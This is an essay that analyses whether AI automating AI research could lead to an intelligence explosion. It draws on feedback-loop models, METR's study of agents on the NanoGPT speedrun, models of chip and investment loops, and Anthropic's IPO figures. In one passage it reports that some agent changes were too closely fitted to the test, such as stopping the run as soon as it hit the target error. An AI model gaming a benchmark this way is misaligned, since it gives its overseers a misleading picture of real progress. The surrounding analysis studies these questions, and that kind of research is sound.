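Some evidence now comes from inside a laboratory, but outsiders can't examine most of it. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that found progress had roughly doubled in speed and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. As quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. This is evidence against a bottleneck that takes effect as soon as AI starts to help with research. But the finding about training compute doesn't rule out a contribution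 from experimental compute. If Anthropic's stock of chips for experiments grew unusually fast that year, some of the gain could have come from additional trial runs.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks.

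## How better models speed up the search for better algorithms

Anthropic might keep the faster research pace that METR found there, or the better models it now builds might speed up its research further. Which one happens depends on whether each improvement speeds up later research more than using up an easy idea slows it down.

### The software loop

In their simplest model of AI research done partly by AI, Cunningham and colleagues hold chips and human researchers fixed. Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, then affects its own rate of improvement, $\dot A$, in two ways. First, existing methods can make new ones easier or harder to find. Second, higher efficiency lets a laboratory train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model helps find further improvements.

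Each effect is a feedback loop. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the strengths of separate loops add up. With $C$ for capability and $\varepsilon_{Y,X}$ for the elasticity of $Y$ with respect to $X$, progress accelerates without outside help if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

Suppose that the direct effect of existing methods is 0.2, that 1% more efficiency raises capability by 1.5%, and that 1% more capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.4%. The total effect is $0.2+1.5\times0.4=0.8$. When efficiency doubles, the laboratory finds 1.74 times as much improvement per year, but it needs twice as much to keep the same percentage growth, so percentage growth slows by 13%.

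The total strength can be less than, equal to or greater than one. In each row of the table, efficiency initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year.

| Total strength | Time for the first fourfold gain | Second fourfold gain | Third fourfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 months | 44 months | 87 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 1.5 | 11 months | 5.5 months | 2.7 months |

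At a strength of 1.5, the times shrink so quickly that efficiency would become infinite after about 22 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of growth. Real research would hit some limit first, so what matters in practice is how long the total stays above one.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. That doesn't follow in this model, because research done entirely by AI can still have a total strength of 0.8 if ideas get harder to find quickly enough. The term "recursive self-improvement" is ambiguous for the same reason. Whitfill and Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, note that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for growth faster than exponential or for progress without humans.

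*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) derives a closely related threshold and also accounts for the delay before an improvement appears in a finished successor model. However much research a laboratory does, each development cycle can multiply a gain by at most the strength of the loop. If that strength is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain grows at most 1.5-fold every six months. More chips or staff can speed up progress without changing whether the loop's strength is above one, so fast progress alone is poor evidence that AI progress has become self-sustaining.

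Burtsev also shows that several laboratories can cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. Suppose that each gain at one laboratory leads to 0.7 times as much further gain there and 0.4 times as much at its only rival, which learns from its methods. If the rival's gains spread in the same way, each gain leads to 1.1 times as much further gain across the two laboratories, which is above the threshold of 1.

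### What one point of capability has to be worth

To put numbers on the loop, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute into a single quantity, research effort $R$. The condition becomes

$$\text{return to research}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1.$$

With $C$ defined as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the last term is the number of ECI points gained per unit of natural log of efficiency, about 6.5. One more point therefore requires about 17% more efficiency, which, with a return to research of one, requires about 17% more research effort in the long run. The loop sustains itself only if the extra point raises research effort by at least that much. Cunningham and colleagues give the threshold as 15% because they work in logarithms, and $1/6.5\approx0.15$.

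The arbitrary size of an ECI point doesn't affect the result. If Epoch AI halved the size of a point, the same efficiency gain would bring 13 points instead of 6.5, and each point would have to raise research effort by half as much.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a survey Anthropic published with its Mythos Preview model in 2026, its technical staff reported becoming about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives the loop a strength of about 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, staff would have needed to become about 12 times as productive.

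If outside inputs to research, such as staff and chips, keep growing steadily, a loop of 0.56 in which better AI speeds up algorithmic research eventually makes efficiency grow $1/(1-0.56)\approx2.3$ times as fast as it would without the loop. This faster progress still depends on growth in those inputs.

### How far the estimate can move

The return of one comes from dividing a threefold annual gain in efficiency by threefold annual growth in research effort. The efficiency figure is Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2012 to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues assume the growth in research effort from rough figures for staff and the world's stock of chips, because they don't know how laboratories divide their spending between staff and chips. The value of 6.5 measures how capability responds to training compute. It applies to better algorithms only if they act like extra compute at every scale,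 which is doubtful for some important methods.

The efficiency estimate makes a large difference. The table keeps the growth in research effort at threefold a year and varies the other two inputs:

| Efficiency gain per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per ECI point | Loop strength if staff are 4 times as productive | Loop strength if they are twice as productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
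| 2-fold | 0.63 | 24% | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% | 1.18 | 0.59 |

If Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain is right, the reported fourfold increase in productivity would already put the loop above one. But some of that gain probably comes from data that companies bought, so the estimate overstates what research effort achieved.

The fourfold figure is also very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity, and they can't observe how long the same tasks would have taken without AI. Technical workers in METR's survey reported only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain, and an earlier METR trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. Labour is also only one input to research. If it accounts for a third of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, and can substitute for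 compute with an elasticity of one, making staff four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold. That is about 3% per ECI point, and the strength of the loop stays below one even with a tenfold efficiency gain.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from being of doubtful use to doing much of the coding. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine of the 16 points, each of those points would have raised productivity by about 15%, right at the threshold. The calculation is fairly good evidence that the loop was below one on average over those years, but much weaker evidence about the newest models.

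### What the laboratories report

One can also estimate the missing link from spending. Cunningham and colleagues treat more capable AI researchers as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. Estimates of the trade-off between training and inference suggest that one ECI point is equivalent to roughly 15 to 30% more inference compute. If laboratories spend their money well, one point raises research effort by that percentage multiplied by inference's share of research spending. At the upper estimate, inference would have to take about half of research spending to reach the 15% threshold, while at the lower estimate even spending everything on inference would fall just short.

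Laboratories don't publish this share, but it is clearly growing. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had risen a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, it is now 10%, and with two thirds of research spending going to compute, each ECI point would raise research effort by at most about 2%. If it started at 0.5%, it is now 50%, and each point would raise research effort by at most about 10%. The hundredfold rise therefore shows that OpenAI finds coding agents much more useful than before, but not whether the loop is close to one.

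The growth in inference also makes the return to research harder to estimate. If AI labour now adds a great deal to research effort but algorithmic progress has not sped up, the return has fallen below the historical estimate.

Anthropic has published more kinds of evidence, though each measures only part of the link. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code isn't necessarily better, and writing code is only part of research. In a test of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025. Only 4 of 18 people surveyed at Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher given three months of work on the surrounding software.

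Anthropic has also divided its model research into 378 task categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. This measure reflects research as a whole better than a count of lines of code does. But outsiders can't check it, because Anthropic published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). The ratings also don't show how much faster the whole project goes, because that depends on the tasks AI hasn't automated.

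### Agents and people on the same problem

Outsiders can test AI research on public problems instead. In July 2026, METR (2026) compared agents and people on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

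METR wanted to find the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the human with a smaller budget and less with a larger one.

The cost of human progress was hard to estimate. Two leading contributors estimated that six of their records, which together gave a 9.8% speed-up, had taken about 140 hours. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised the model's estimates by 58% to match what contributors had said. Both methods gave roughly 14 to 16 hours per 1% of speed-up, or about \$2,500 at \$150 an hour. These figures leave out much of the time spent on background reading and discussion, including about 500 hours that one contributor reported.

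METR gave each of six models up to \$10,000 and five days to improve a record from March 2026, with 32 H100 chips for experiments. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR timed their programs again. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speed-up of about 1%, and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Their expenditure horizons were \$2,300 and \$3,300. At \$150 an hour, \$3,300 pays for 22 hours of human work, whereas people had put an estimated \$250,000 worth of work into the whole competition.

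The competition's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which it found by studying what was taking up time. Other changes were too closely fitted to the test, such as stopping the run as soon as it reached the target error. Most of the agents' work was adjusting settings, which he thought was less useful for other models.

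The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. Opus 4.8's horizon is \$120 if a 1% speed-up costs people \$1,000, and \$14,400 if it costs them \$10,000. The agents also used chips wastefully, and experiments made up 70 to 90% of most bills, but cheaper experiments would not have raised the speed-up at which the agents levelled off. METR tested agents working alone, so the results don't measure how much they could help a skilled person. The Decoder notes that the study left out three newer models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.

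One finding about the human work makes a self-sustaining loop look more likely. As training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, the cost of each further 1% speed-up hardly changed. If ideas don't get harder to find, the direct effect of existing methods in the loop formula is one, and any help from better models raises the total above one. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The finding covers a single doubling of speed and relies partly on rough estimates of working hours from a language model. Before that period, each 1% had cost only about \$200, mostly because contributors were importing methods others had already invented.

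### Picking the low apples

Why not run a successful agent twice and get twice the improvement? Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but slowly. Agents pick faster and more cheaply, but reach only a share $\lambda$ near the ground. If people and agents spend $x_H$ and $x_A$ and find apples at rates $r_H$ and $r_A$, the share left on the tree is

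$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}.$$

Suppose agents can find 30% of the possible algorithmic improvements, and find those ten times as fast per dollar as people do. One unit of spending is the amount people would need to find 63% of all the improvements without agents.

| Spending | Apples left by people alone | Apples left by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 81% |
| 0.34 | 71% | 71% |
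| 1 | 37% | 70% |
| 3 | 5% | 70% |

The expenditure horizon here is 0.34, beyond which more money for agents adds almost nothing. The best plan is to spend the first 0.135 units on agents and the rest on people. This saves about 0.12 units compared with using only people, whether the total budget is one unit or a hundred. In this model, agents therefore bring a one-time jump, after which people make progress at the same percentage rate as before. The next jump comes when a better AI model can make progress beyond the point where the current one stalls.

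The NanoGPT results broadly fit this pattern. Most agents made their gains early, and in the better runs each further gain cost more than the last. Human contributors also found deeper improvements, such as Muon, a new way of updating a model's weights. Muon cut training time by 21%, and developers later used it in models with hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

Agents should do best where they can test ideas quickly. Cunningham and Shetty expect many easy improvements in prompting and in the software around a model, but fewer in pre-training, where testing whether an idea works at scale requires a long and expensive run.

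A series of jumps in algorithmic progress can still become self-sustaining if the improvements that one generation of models finds add more to the next generation's ability to find improvements than that generation gained over its predecessor. That depends on how many undiscovered improvements are just slightly too hard for current agents to find, which nobody has measured.

The apple-picking model leaves out several relevant factors. Human discoveries can create new easy improvements for agents, and agents can make people faster instead of working alone. Frequent model releases might also make the separate jumps look like smooth progress.

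### Growth spurts

Uneven progress can stop a loop even when it is strong at first. In Cunningham and colleagues' case of a training run that needs two algorithms, overall efficiency is

$$\frac{1}{A}=\frac{1}{A_1}+\frac{1}{A_2}.$$

AI helps improve only $A_2$. When each algorithm accounts for half the cost, a 1% increase in $A_2$ raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but this effect shrinks as $A_2$ improves.

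The slowdown can begin early. Suppose a 1% gain in overall efficiency raises the rate of improvement in $A_2$ by 4%, and past improvements in $A_2$ have no direct effect on that rate. The loop through $A_2$ starts with a strength of $4\times0.5=2$, well above the threshold, and overall growth accelerates. But growth peaks when $A_2$ has improved by 50% and overall efficiency by only 20%. It then slows, and overall efficiency can never more than double unless $A_1$ also improves. A laboratory that saw only the initial acceleration could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

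AI systems might become much better at improving algorithms that a computer can score, without improving as much at judgement or other work. The feedback loop between better models and better algorithms requires only the ability to do AI research, so algorithmic efficiency could accelerate while AI's usefulness elsewhere grew at its usual pace. A single number such as ECI might not show this difference, and it could also rise because models got better at benchmarks that have little to do with research.

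### Limits to working in parallel

AI could make researchers very plentiful, but a thousand copies that all run the same experiment learn no more than one. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) models useful research effort as depending on the scarcer of two inputs, researchers and the means of dividing and recombining their work. Most economic models instead assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there are.

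Trammell gives two reasons to doubt this. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Researchers also have to coordinate, which means avoiding repeated work, learning from each other's results and fitting their findings together. AI systems doing research should find coordination easier than people do, since they can share code and records without years of training. That may bring a large but limited one-time gain.

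A laboratory can raise the limit with better tools, such as software that coordinates teams of agents. The long-run result then depends on how quickly those tools improve. Suppose automated research effort would grow in proportion to efficiency, and that each 1% gain in efficiency makes the next 1% gain 0.5% harder.

| Rise in the limit on useful effort for each 1% gain in efficiency | Growth rate after efficiency has risen 16-fold |
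|---|---|
| 1% or more | 4 times the initial rate |
| 0.75% | 2 times the initial rate |
| 0.5% | The initial rate |

All three rows assume that the limit binds from the start, unless it rises at least as quickly as research effort. At 0.75%, there is still an explosion, but it is slower. At 0.5%, automation can lead to a faster steady pace without lasting acceleration. Historical data on efficiency and research staff can't be used to tell these cases apart if laboratories have never had enough researchers for coordination to become the main limit.

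Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents a fixed time to improve NanoGPT training. METR's study instead measured how gains changed with one agent's budget. An agent may have stopped making gains because it couldn't find more ideas, whereas a larger group might do no better than a smaller one because its members had the same ideas.

### More tasks or more researchers

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues uses one number for capability. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how productive it is at them, and adds the strength of bottlenecks as a third factor. Tadepalli builds a similar distinction between share and productivity into a model of the software loop and finds that both have to improve quickly enough.

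In Tadepalli's model, "capability" is the share of tasks AI can do, and "efficiency" is how much work it does per unit of inference compute. Research tasks are gross complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the tasks people still have to do limit total research effort. With unlimited compute, research effort can rise at most about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it can do 90%. But if the available chips can run only as many AI researchers as there are human ones, research effort can at most double, even if AI can do almost everything.

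Each condition compares an annual growth rate with the growth of research effort, for which Tadepalli uses staff numbers. For efficiency, the ratio is

$$\frac{0.92}{0.86}\approx1.07,$$

just above the threshold of one. For capability, it is about 3.45. That estimate uses METR's time horizon, of which Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software. On the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

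Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs over plausible ranges. Tadepalli stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, and uncertainty about how quickly it improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew slowest, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth produced one.

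The high figure for capability may be an overestimate. It rests on counting a task as automated once AI can complete tasks of that length half the time, and on assuming that a laboratory's research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's 96 tasks. Real projects may also need human judgement even on short tasks. If so, capability could be as much of a constraint as efficiency.

The efficiency figure is fragile for different reasons. It combines an estimate based on the falling prices of open models with estimates of training efficiency, although only the cost of running models directly affects the supply of AI researchers. It also leaves experimental compute out of research effort. Using Ho and Whitfill's weighted growth rate of about 1.15 for OpenAI's staff and compute lowers the ratio from 1.07 to 0.8. The loop would then be too weak even if AI could take over research tasks very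 quickly.

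## Feedback loops that run through chips and investment

A software feedback loop that is slightly too weak to sustain itself on a fixed stock of chips could still be part of a stronger loop that includes chip design and production. AI systems can help design better chips and may one day build and run the factories that make them. Revenue from AI can fund more chips and factories. Historically, research on chips has had higher returns than research on software, but the loops that run through chips are much slower.

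### Three loops and their delays

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and post-training, which developers use to train better AI. In the chip-technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (chip-making machines), so the same number of factories can produce better chips. Google's AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve are small early examples. The chip-production loop also needs robots, because AI has to take over the whole production process, from mining raw materials to building and running factories.

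| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room to raise effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 50% | $10^{12}$-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and print new chips | 65% | 75% | $10^{6}$-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | 90% | $10^{5}$-fold |

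Forethought calls these numbers very rough. The probabilities are conditional on AI already doing all the work in the loop and on no regulation or conflict slowing it down.

If the software and chip-technology loops were independent, the chance that at least one was strong enough would be 82.5%. Forethought's figure of 75% is lower, presumably because some problems could weaken both loops. For example, more intelligence might not help much with research of any kind. Two loops can also succeed together when neither would alone. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) adds the loops' returns together, so two returns of 0.7 make 1.4, above the threshold of one.

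The delays matter partly because they affect which loop starts first. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can get training data by recording their own staff at work. Chip researchers work at other companies, often pass on their skills through apprenticeship, and have to test many ideas on physical equipment. Forethought therefore expects AI to take over software research first, then chip research, and chip production last.

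A better chip design also does nothing for AI until enough of the new chips are running, which takes less time when the stock of chips is growing quickly. If total computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it comes from chips less than a year old, even if owners never retire the old ones. If growth slowed to 1.3-fold a year, the share would be 23%, and a better design would take much longer to affect AI.

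### Why research on chips might pay off better

The case for the chip-technology loop starts with past returns to hardware research. According to Forethought, every doubling of all the inputs to that research has come with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. For software, it cites estimates ranging from 0.8 doublings for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Its central estimate for AI software is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

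Forethought assumes that human thought makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. AI would supply only that part, so Forethought cuts the return from 5 to 3. It then doubles the return to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable models as well as run more copies of them. Finally, it lowers the return to about 4 because the easiest improvements come first, and somewhat further because experts think current chip technology is nearing its limits.

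The doubling is the weakest step, since nobody has measured how much more useful a model becomes for chip research when it trains on better chips. Without the doubling, the other adjustments still leave a return of about 2. But such returns can't last long on current technology, which Forethought expects to improve only about a hundredfold more, or fewer than seven doublings. The full millionfold improvement would require chips that use close to the minimum energy physically possible per calculation.

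The argument is simplest for chip production. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so doubling the inputs doubles the output. Any improvement in the robots then raises the return above one, unless raw materials become harder to extract faster than technology improves. This requires robots that can do every job in the supply chain, and robots that could do only 5% or even 50% of those jobs would fall far short.

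### How software and hardware can push each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research as a network, where progress in one sector can speed up progress in others. The simplest version has two sectors, software $S$ and hardware $H$. Their percentage growth rates can be written as

$$g_S \propto \frac{H^{a}}{S^{\beta_S}}, \qquad g_H \propto \frac{S^{b}}{H^{\beta_H}}.$$

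The exponents $\beta_S$ and $\beta_H$ describe diminishing returns. If $\beta_S$ is 1, software that is 1% better grows 1% more slowly in percentage terms, because ideas have become harder to find. With one sector on its own, the return to research is the inverse of this number. The exponents $a$ and $b$ are spillovers. If $a$ is 0.5, 1% better hardware makes software grow 0.5% faster. Growth explodes if the product of the spillovers is greater than the product of the diminishing returns:

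$$ab > \beta_S\,\beta_H.$$

If diminishing returns are 1 for software and 0.2 for hardware, their product is 0.2. Spillovers of 0.5 each are enough because their product, 0.25, exceeds this, but spillovers of 0.4 each give only 0.16.

Whether the sectors speed up or slow down depends on how much improvement each needs from the other. With spillovers of 0.5, hardware has to improve by 2% for every 1% improvement in software to keep software growing at a steady rate. Each 1% improvement in software can support a 2.5% improvement in hardware without slowing hardware's growth. That is more than the 2% software needs, so both sectors speed up. With spillovers of 0.4, software needs a 2.5% improvement in hardware but can support only 2%, so both sectors slow down.

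Here, if either hardware or software stopped improving, the other would improve ever more slowly.

The two cases would also look similar for a long time. Once the two sectors have settled into a steady ratio, each doubling of software efficiency raises both growth rates by only about 5% in the successful case and lowers them by about 5% in the unsuccessful one. It would take many doublings, and better data than anyone has today, to tell which side of the threshold AI was on.

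### How much automation is enough

The full condition covers any number of sectors and adds an economic loop, in which better technology raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

A short sum reproduces the main thresholds in Davidson and colleagues' calibration. Better software and better hardware both increase the amount of work that AI researchers can do, and this extra labour is available to every sector at once. Each sector then contributes its return to research, $r_i$, multiplied by the share of its research tasks that AI does, $f_i$. The total has to exceed one:

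$$\sum_i f_i r_i > 1.$$

The calibration uses a return of about 1 for software and 5 for hardware.

| Sectors where AI does research | Share of tasks needed | How the sum gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Software only | 100% | 1/1 |
| Hardware only | 20% | 1/5 |
| Both | 17% | 1/(1 + 5) |
| All sectors of the economy | 13% | 1/7.7 |

By this arithmetic, all the other sectors together contribute about 1.7.

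These percentages are surprisingly low, mainly because of hardware. Automating a fifth of hardware research would reach the threshold, while automating all software research would only just reach it. In the calibrated simulation, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere leads to a singularity in about six years. A singularity is a date at which technology in the model becomes infinite, so some limit outside the model must have stopped this growth by then.

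If automation is instead the same in every sector, 15% gives a singularity after about 16 years and 20% after about 9. (The paper's running text swaps these two figures.) A loop further above the threshold does not always reach a singularity sooner. The uniform 20% case has a sum of about 1.5, compared with about 1.3 for the six-year case, yet it takes longer, presumably because full automation speeds up software a great deal from the start.

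### What the six years depend on

The software return of about 1 comes from chess engines, which are a questionable guide to language models. A programmer can test a change to a chess engine by having it play thousands of quick games, but tests of pre-training methods are slow and expensive.

The threshold is less sensitive to the return on software research than one might expect. If that return is 0.5, fully automating software research would no longer be enough, but also automating 7.5% of research elsewhere would make up the difference. A much more pessimistic case uses a software return of 0.3, which follows from Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI if experimental compute stays fixed, and Forethought's return of 3 for the thinking part of hardware research. That case would require about 15% automation elsewhere. It is probably too pessimistic, since better hardware would also provide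 more experimental compute.

The simulation also assumes unrealistic investment rates. In this kind of model, the share of output invested affects the date but not the threshold, which depends only on elasticities and returns. If more realistic investment halved all the initial growth rates, every later step would take twice as long, and the six years would become twelve.

The most important assumption is that automated and human research tasks have an elasticity of substitution of one. If AI does 5% of the tasks at that elasticity, each millionfold increase in AI labour doubles research effort, with no ceiling. I find it hard to believe that a laboratory could keep speeding up its research by doing more and more of the same 5% of tasks.

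### Automation against bottlenecks

If research tasks are gross complements, as in Tadepalli's model, there is a ceiling. With unlimited AI labour on a share $f$ of the tasks, and people concentrating on the rest, research effort can rise at most by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-f}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest gain from automating 5% of tasks | Largest gain from automating 20% | Cut in the remaining human tasks needed to double the ceiling |
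|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.11-fold | 1.6-fold | 29% |
| 0.7 | 1.19-fold | 2.1-fold | 19% |
| 0.9 | 1.67-fold | 9.3-fold | 7% |
| 1 | no ceiling | no ceiling | none |

The low thresholds therefore disappear once the elasticity falls below one. No fixed share below 100%, even 90%, can then sustain an explosion unless returns to research are so high that a constant number of people could also cause one. Davidson and colleagues find that their result still holds despite bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over new tasks fast enough.

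The last column shows how fast AI must take over tasks. At an elasticity of 0.5, it must automate 29% of the tasks people still do each time research effort doubles. If effort doubles once a year, that percentage is the same every year. In an explosion, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, so automation must speed up too. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 6 and the third 3. People's share of the tasks must then fall to 71% after 12 months, 50% after 18 and 35% after 21. If this pattern continues, AI must take over the last human task by the end of the second year.

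Whether AI could keep up depends on how tasks differ in difficulty. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. At an elasticity of 0.5, this would raise the ceiling sixfold per doubling, more than enough for some time. But the 60% estimate comes from software tasks and is probably too high even for them. In chip research, a growing share of the remaining work would involve handling materials and machines, where progress has been slower. In the simple model, 5 or 20% automation is enough to start an explosion that runs through chips, but the version with bottlenecks requires nearly complete automation of some very physical work.

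### How long each cycle takes

Growth models of this sort usually assume that every improvement feeds back immediately. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead models the loop as a series of steps that each take time. Ord calls the length of a step the generation time, and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many cycles fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the gains become. A singularity requires the cycles to shorten so fast that infinitely many fit into a finite period. The gains then need not grow from one cycle to the next, as long as they add up without limit.

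Ord uses an example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose AI does all the work of doubling computing speed, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The table compares this with a case where no doubling can take less than six months, perhaps because factories need that long to print the new chips.

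| Doubling | Finished after, with no minimum | Finished after, with a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 36 months | 36 months |
| Third | 42 months | 42 months |
| Fourth | 45 months | 48 months |
| Fifth | 46.5 months | 54 months |
| Sixth | 47.3 months | 60 months |

With no minimum, speed becomes infinite after four years, whereas with the minimum it reaches 16 times its initial level by then and quadruples every year afterwards. That is still very fast for a chip, but it is ordinary exponential growth. The two cases are identical for the first three and a half years.

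Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching a singularity. If capability rises by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continues, it eventually grows faster than any exponential but is still finite at every date. Ord thinks this kind of growth is much more likely than a true singularity once one accounts for delays. He adds that a measured return above one over some period can't confirm that an explosion is under way, because that depends on how the loop behaves later.

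In Ord's examples, a feedback cycle can take seconds (an agent rewriting the software around it), months (a better pre-training method) or decades (a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips). Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably double every day or so, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. It points out that developers can test some post-training improvements within a day. It also notes that the number of fruit flies, and therefore of fruit fly brains, can double within days, which suggests that physical production could also be quick.

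Ord replies that the fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own software around the same model will probably soon run out of improvements. This seems right to me, and the fruit fly shows only that nature can copy a working design quickly, not that a factory for a new design can be built quickly. But progress could still be worryingly fast even with a limit on cycle time. If AI made research ten times as fast and then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

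The delays also matter for the six-year result. Six years is long compared with the three months it takes to train an AI model, so a continuous model is a reasonable approximation for software. But if a full cycle of designing, printing and installing chips takes two years, only three cycles fit into six years. Hardware contributes most of the feedback strength in Davidson and colleagues' calibration, and it is also where their model is most likely to overestimate the speed of progress.

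Forethought describes three ways these feedback loops could play out. In the first, software and chip technology together are too weak to speed up progress quickly, so it accelerates only gradually as robots build more factories. In the second, a rapid software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and fades, and the chip loops later start slowly. In the third, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in the chip loops before the software gains run out. The second and third differ mainly in whether very capable AI can make factories much faster to build, which depends on construction and machinery as much as on AI.

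### Whether AI pays for its own chips

The economic loop already exists. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for the compute used to build better models. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing in October 2026 shows how fast revenue can grow. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), revenue was \$386 million in 2024, \$4.59 billion in 2025 and \$16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

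Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reports that Anthropic's second-quarter revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier, while compute and infrastructure costs rose 300%. Revenue per dollar of compute therefore rose about 3.7-fold. Better models probably explain much of that, although a company can also raise this ratio by shifting chips from training to serving customers.

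In the same quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of \$974 million on revenue of \$11.56 billion, its first operating profit in the six quarters covered by the filing, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Its \$80.7 billion net loss for the half-year was mostly an accounting charge, because its rising valuation made its convertible notes more valuable. But the named compute contracts in the filing add up to roughly \$637 billion, or almost 14 years of revenue at the second-quarter rate. Some of them run for many years, and one with Google lasts until 2033. Even so, Anthropic can pay for the contracts only if its revenue keeps growing a great deal or investors keep supplying money.

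Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's total compute commitments higher, at roughly \$800 billion, and thinks "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, is the core of its business plan. If so, the economic loop partly depends on the software loop, because Anthropic is ordering chips now and expects AI-driven research to make them worth buying. He also says Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though he expects it to pick up again.

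Most of the spending on data centres comes from larger companies. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over \$210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend \$720 to 740 billion in 2026 as a whole. Not all of this is for AI, but AI is why it is growing so fast.

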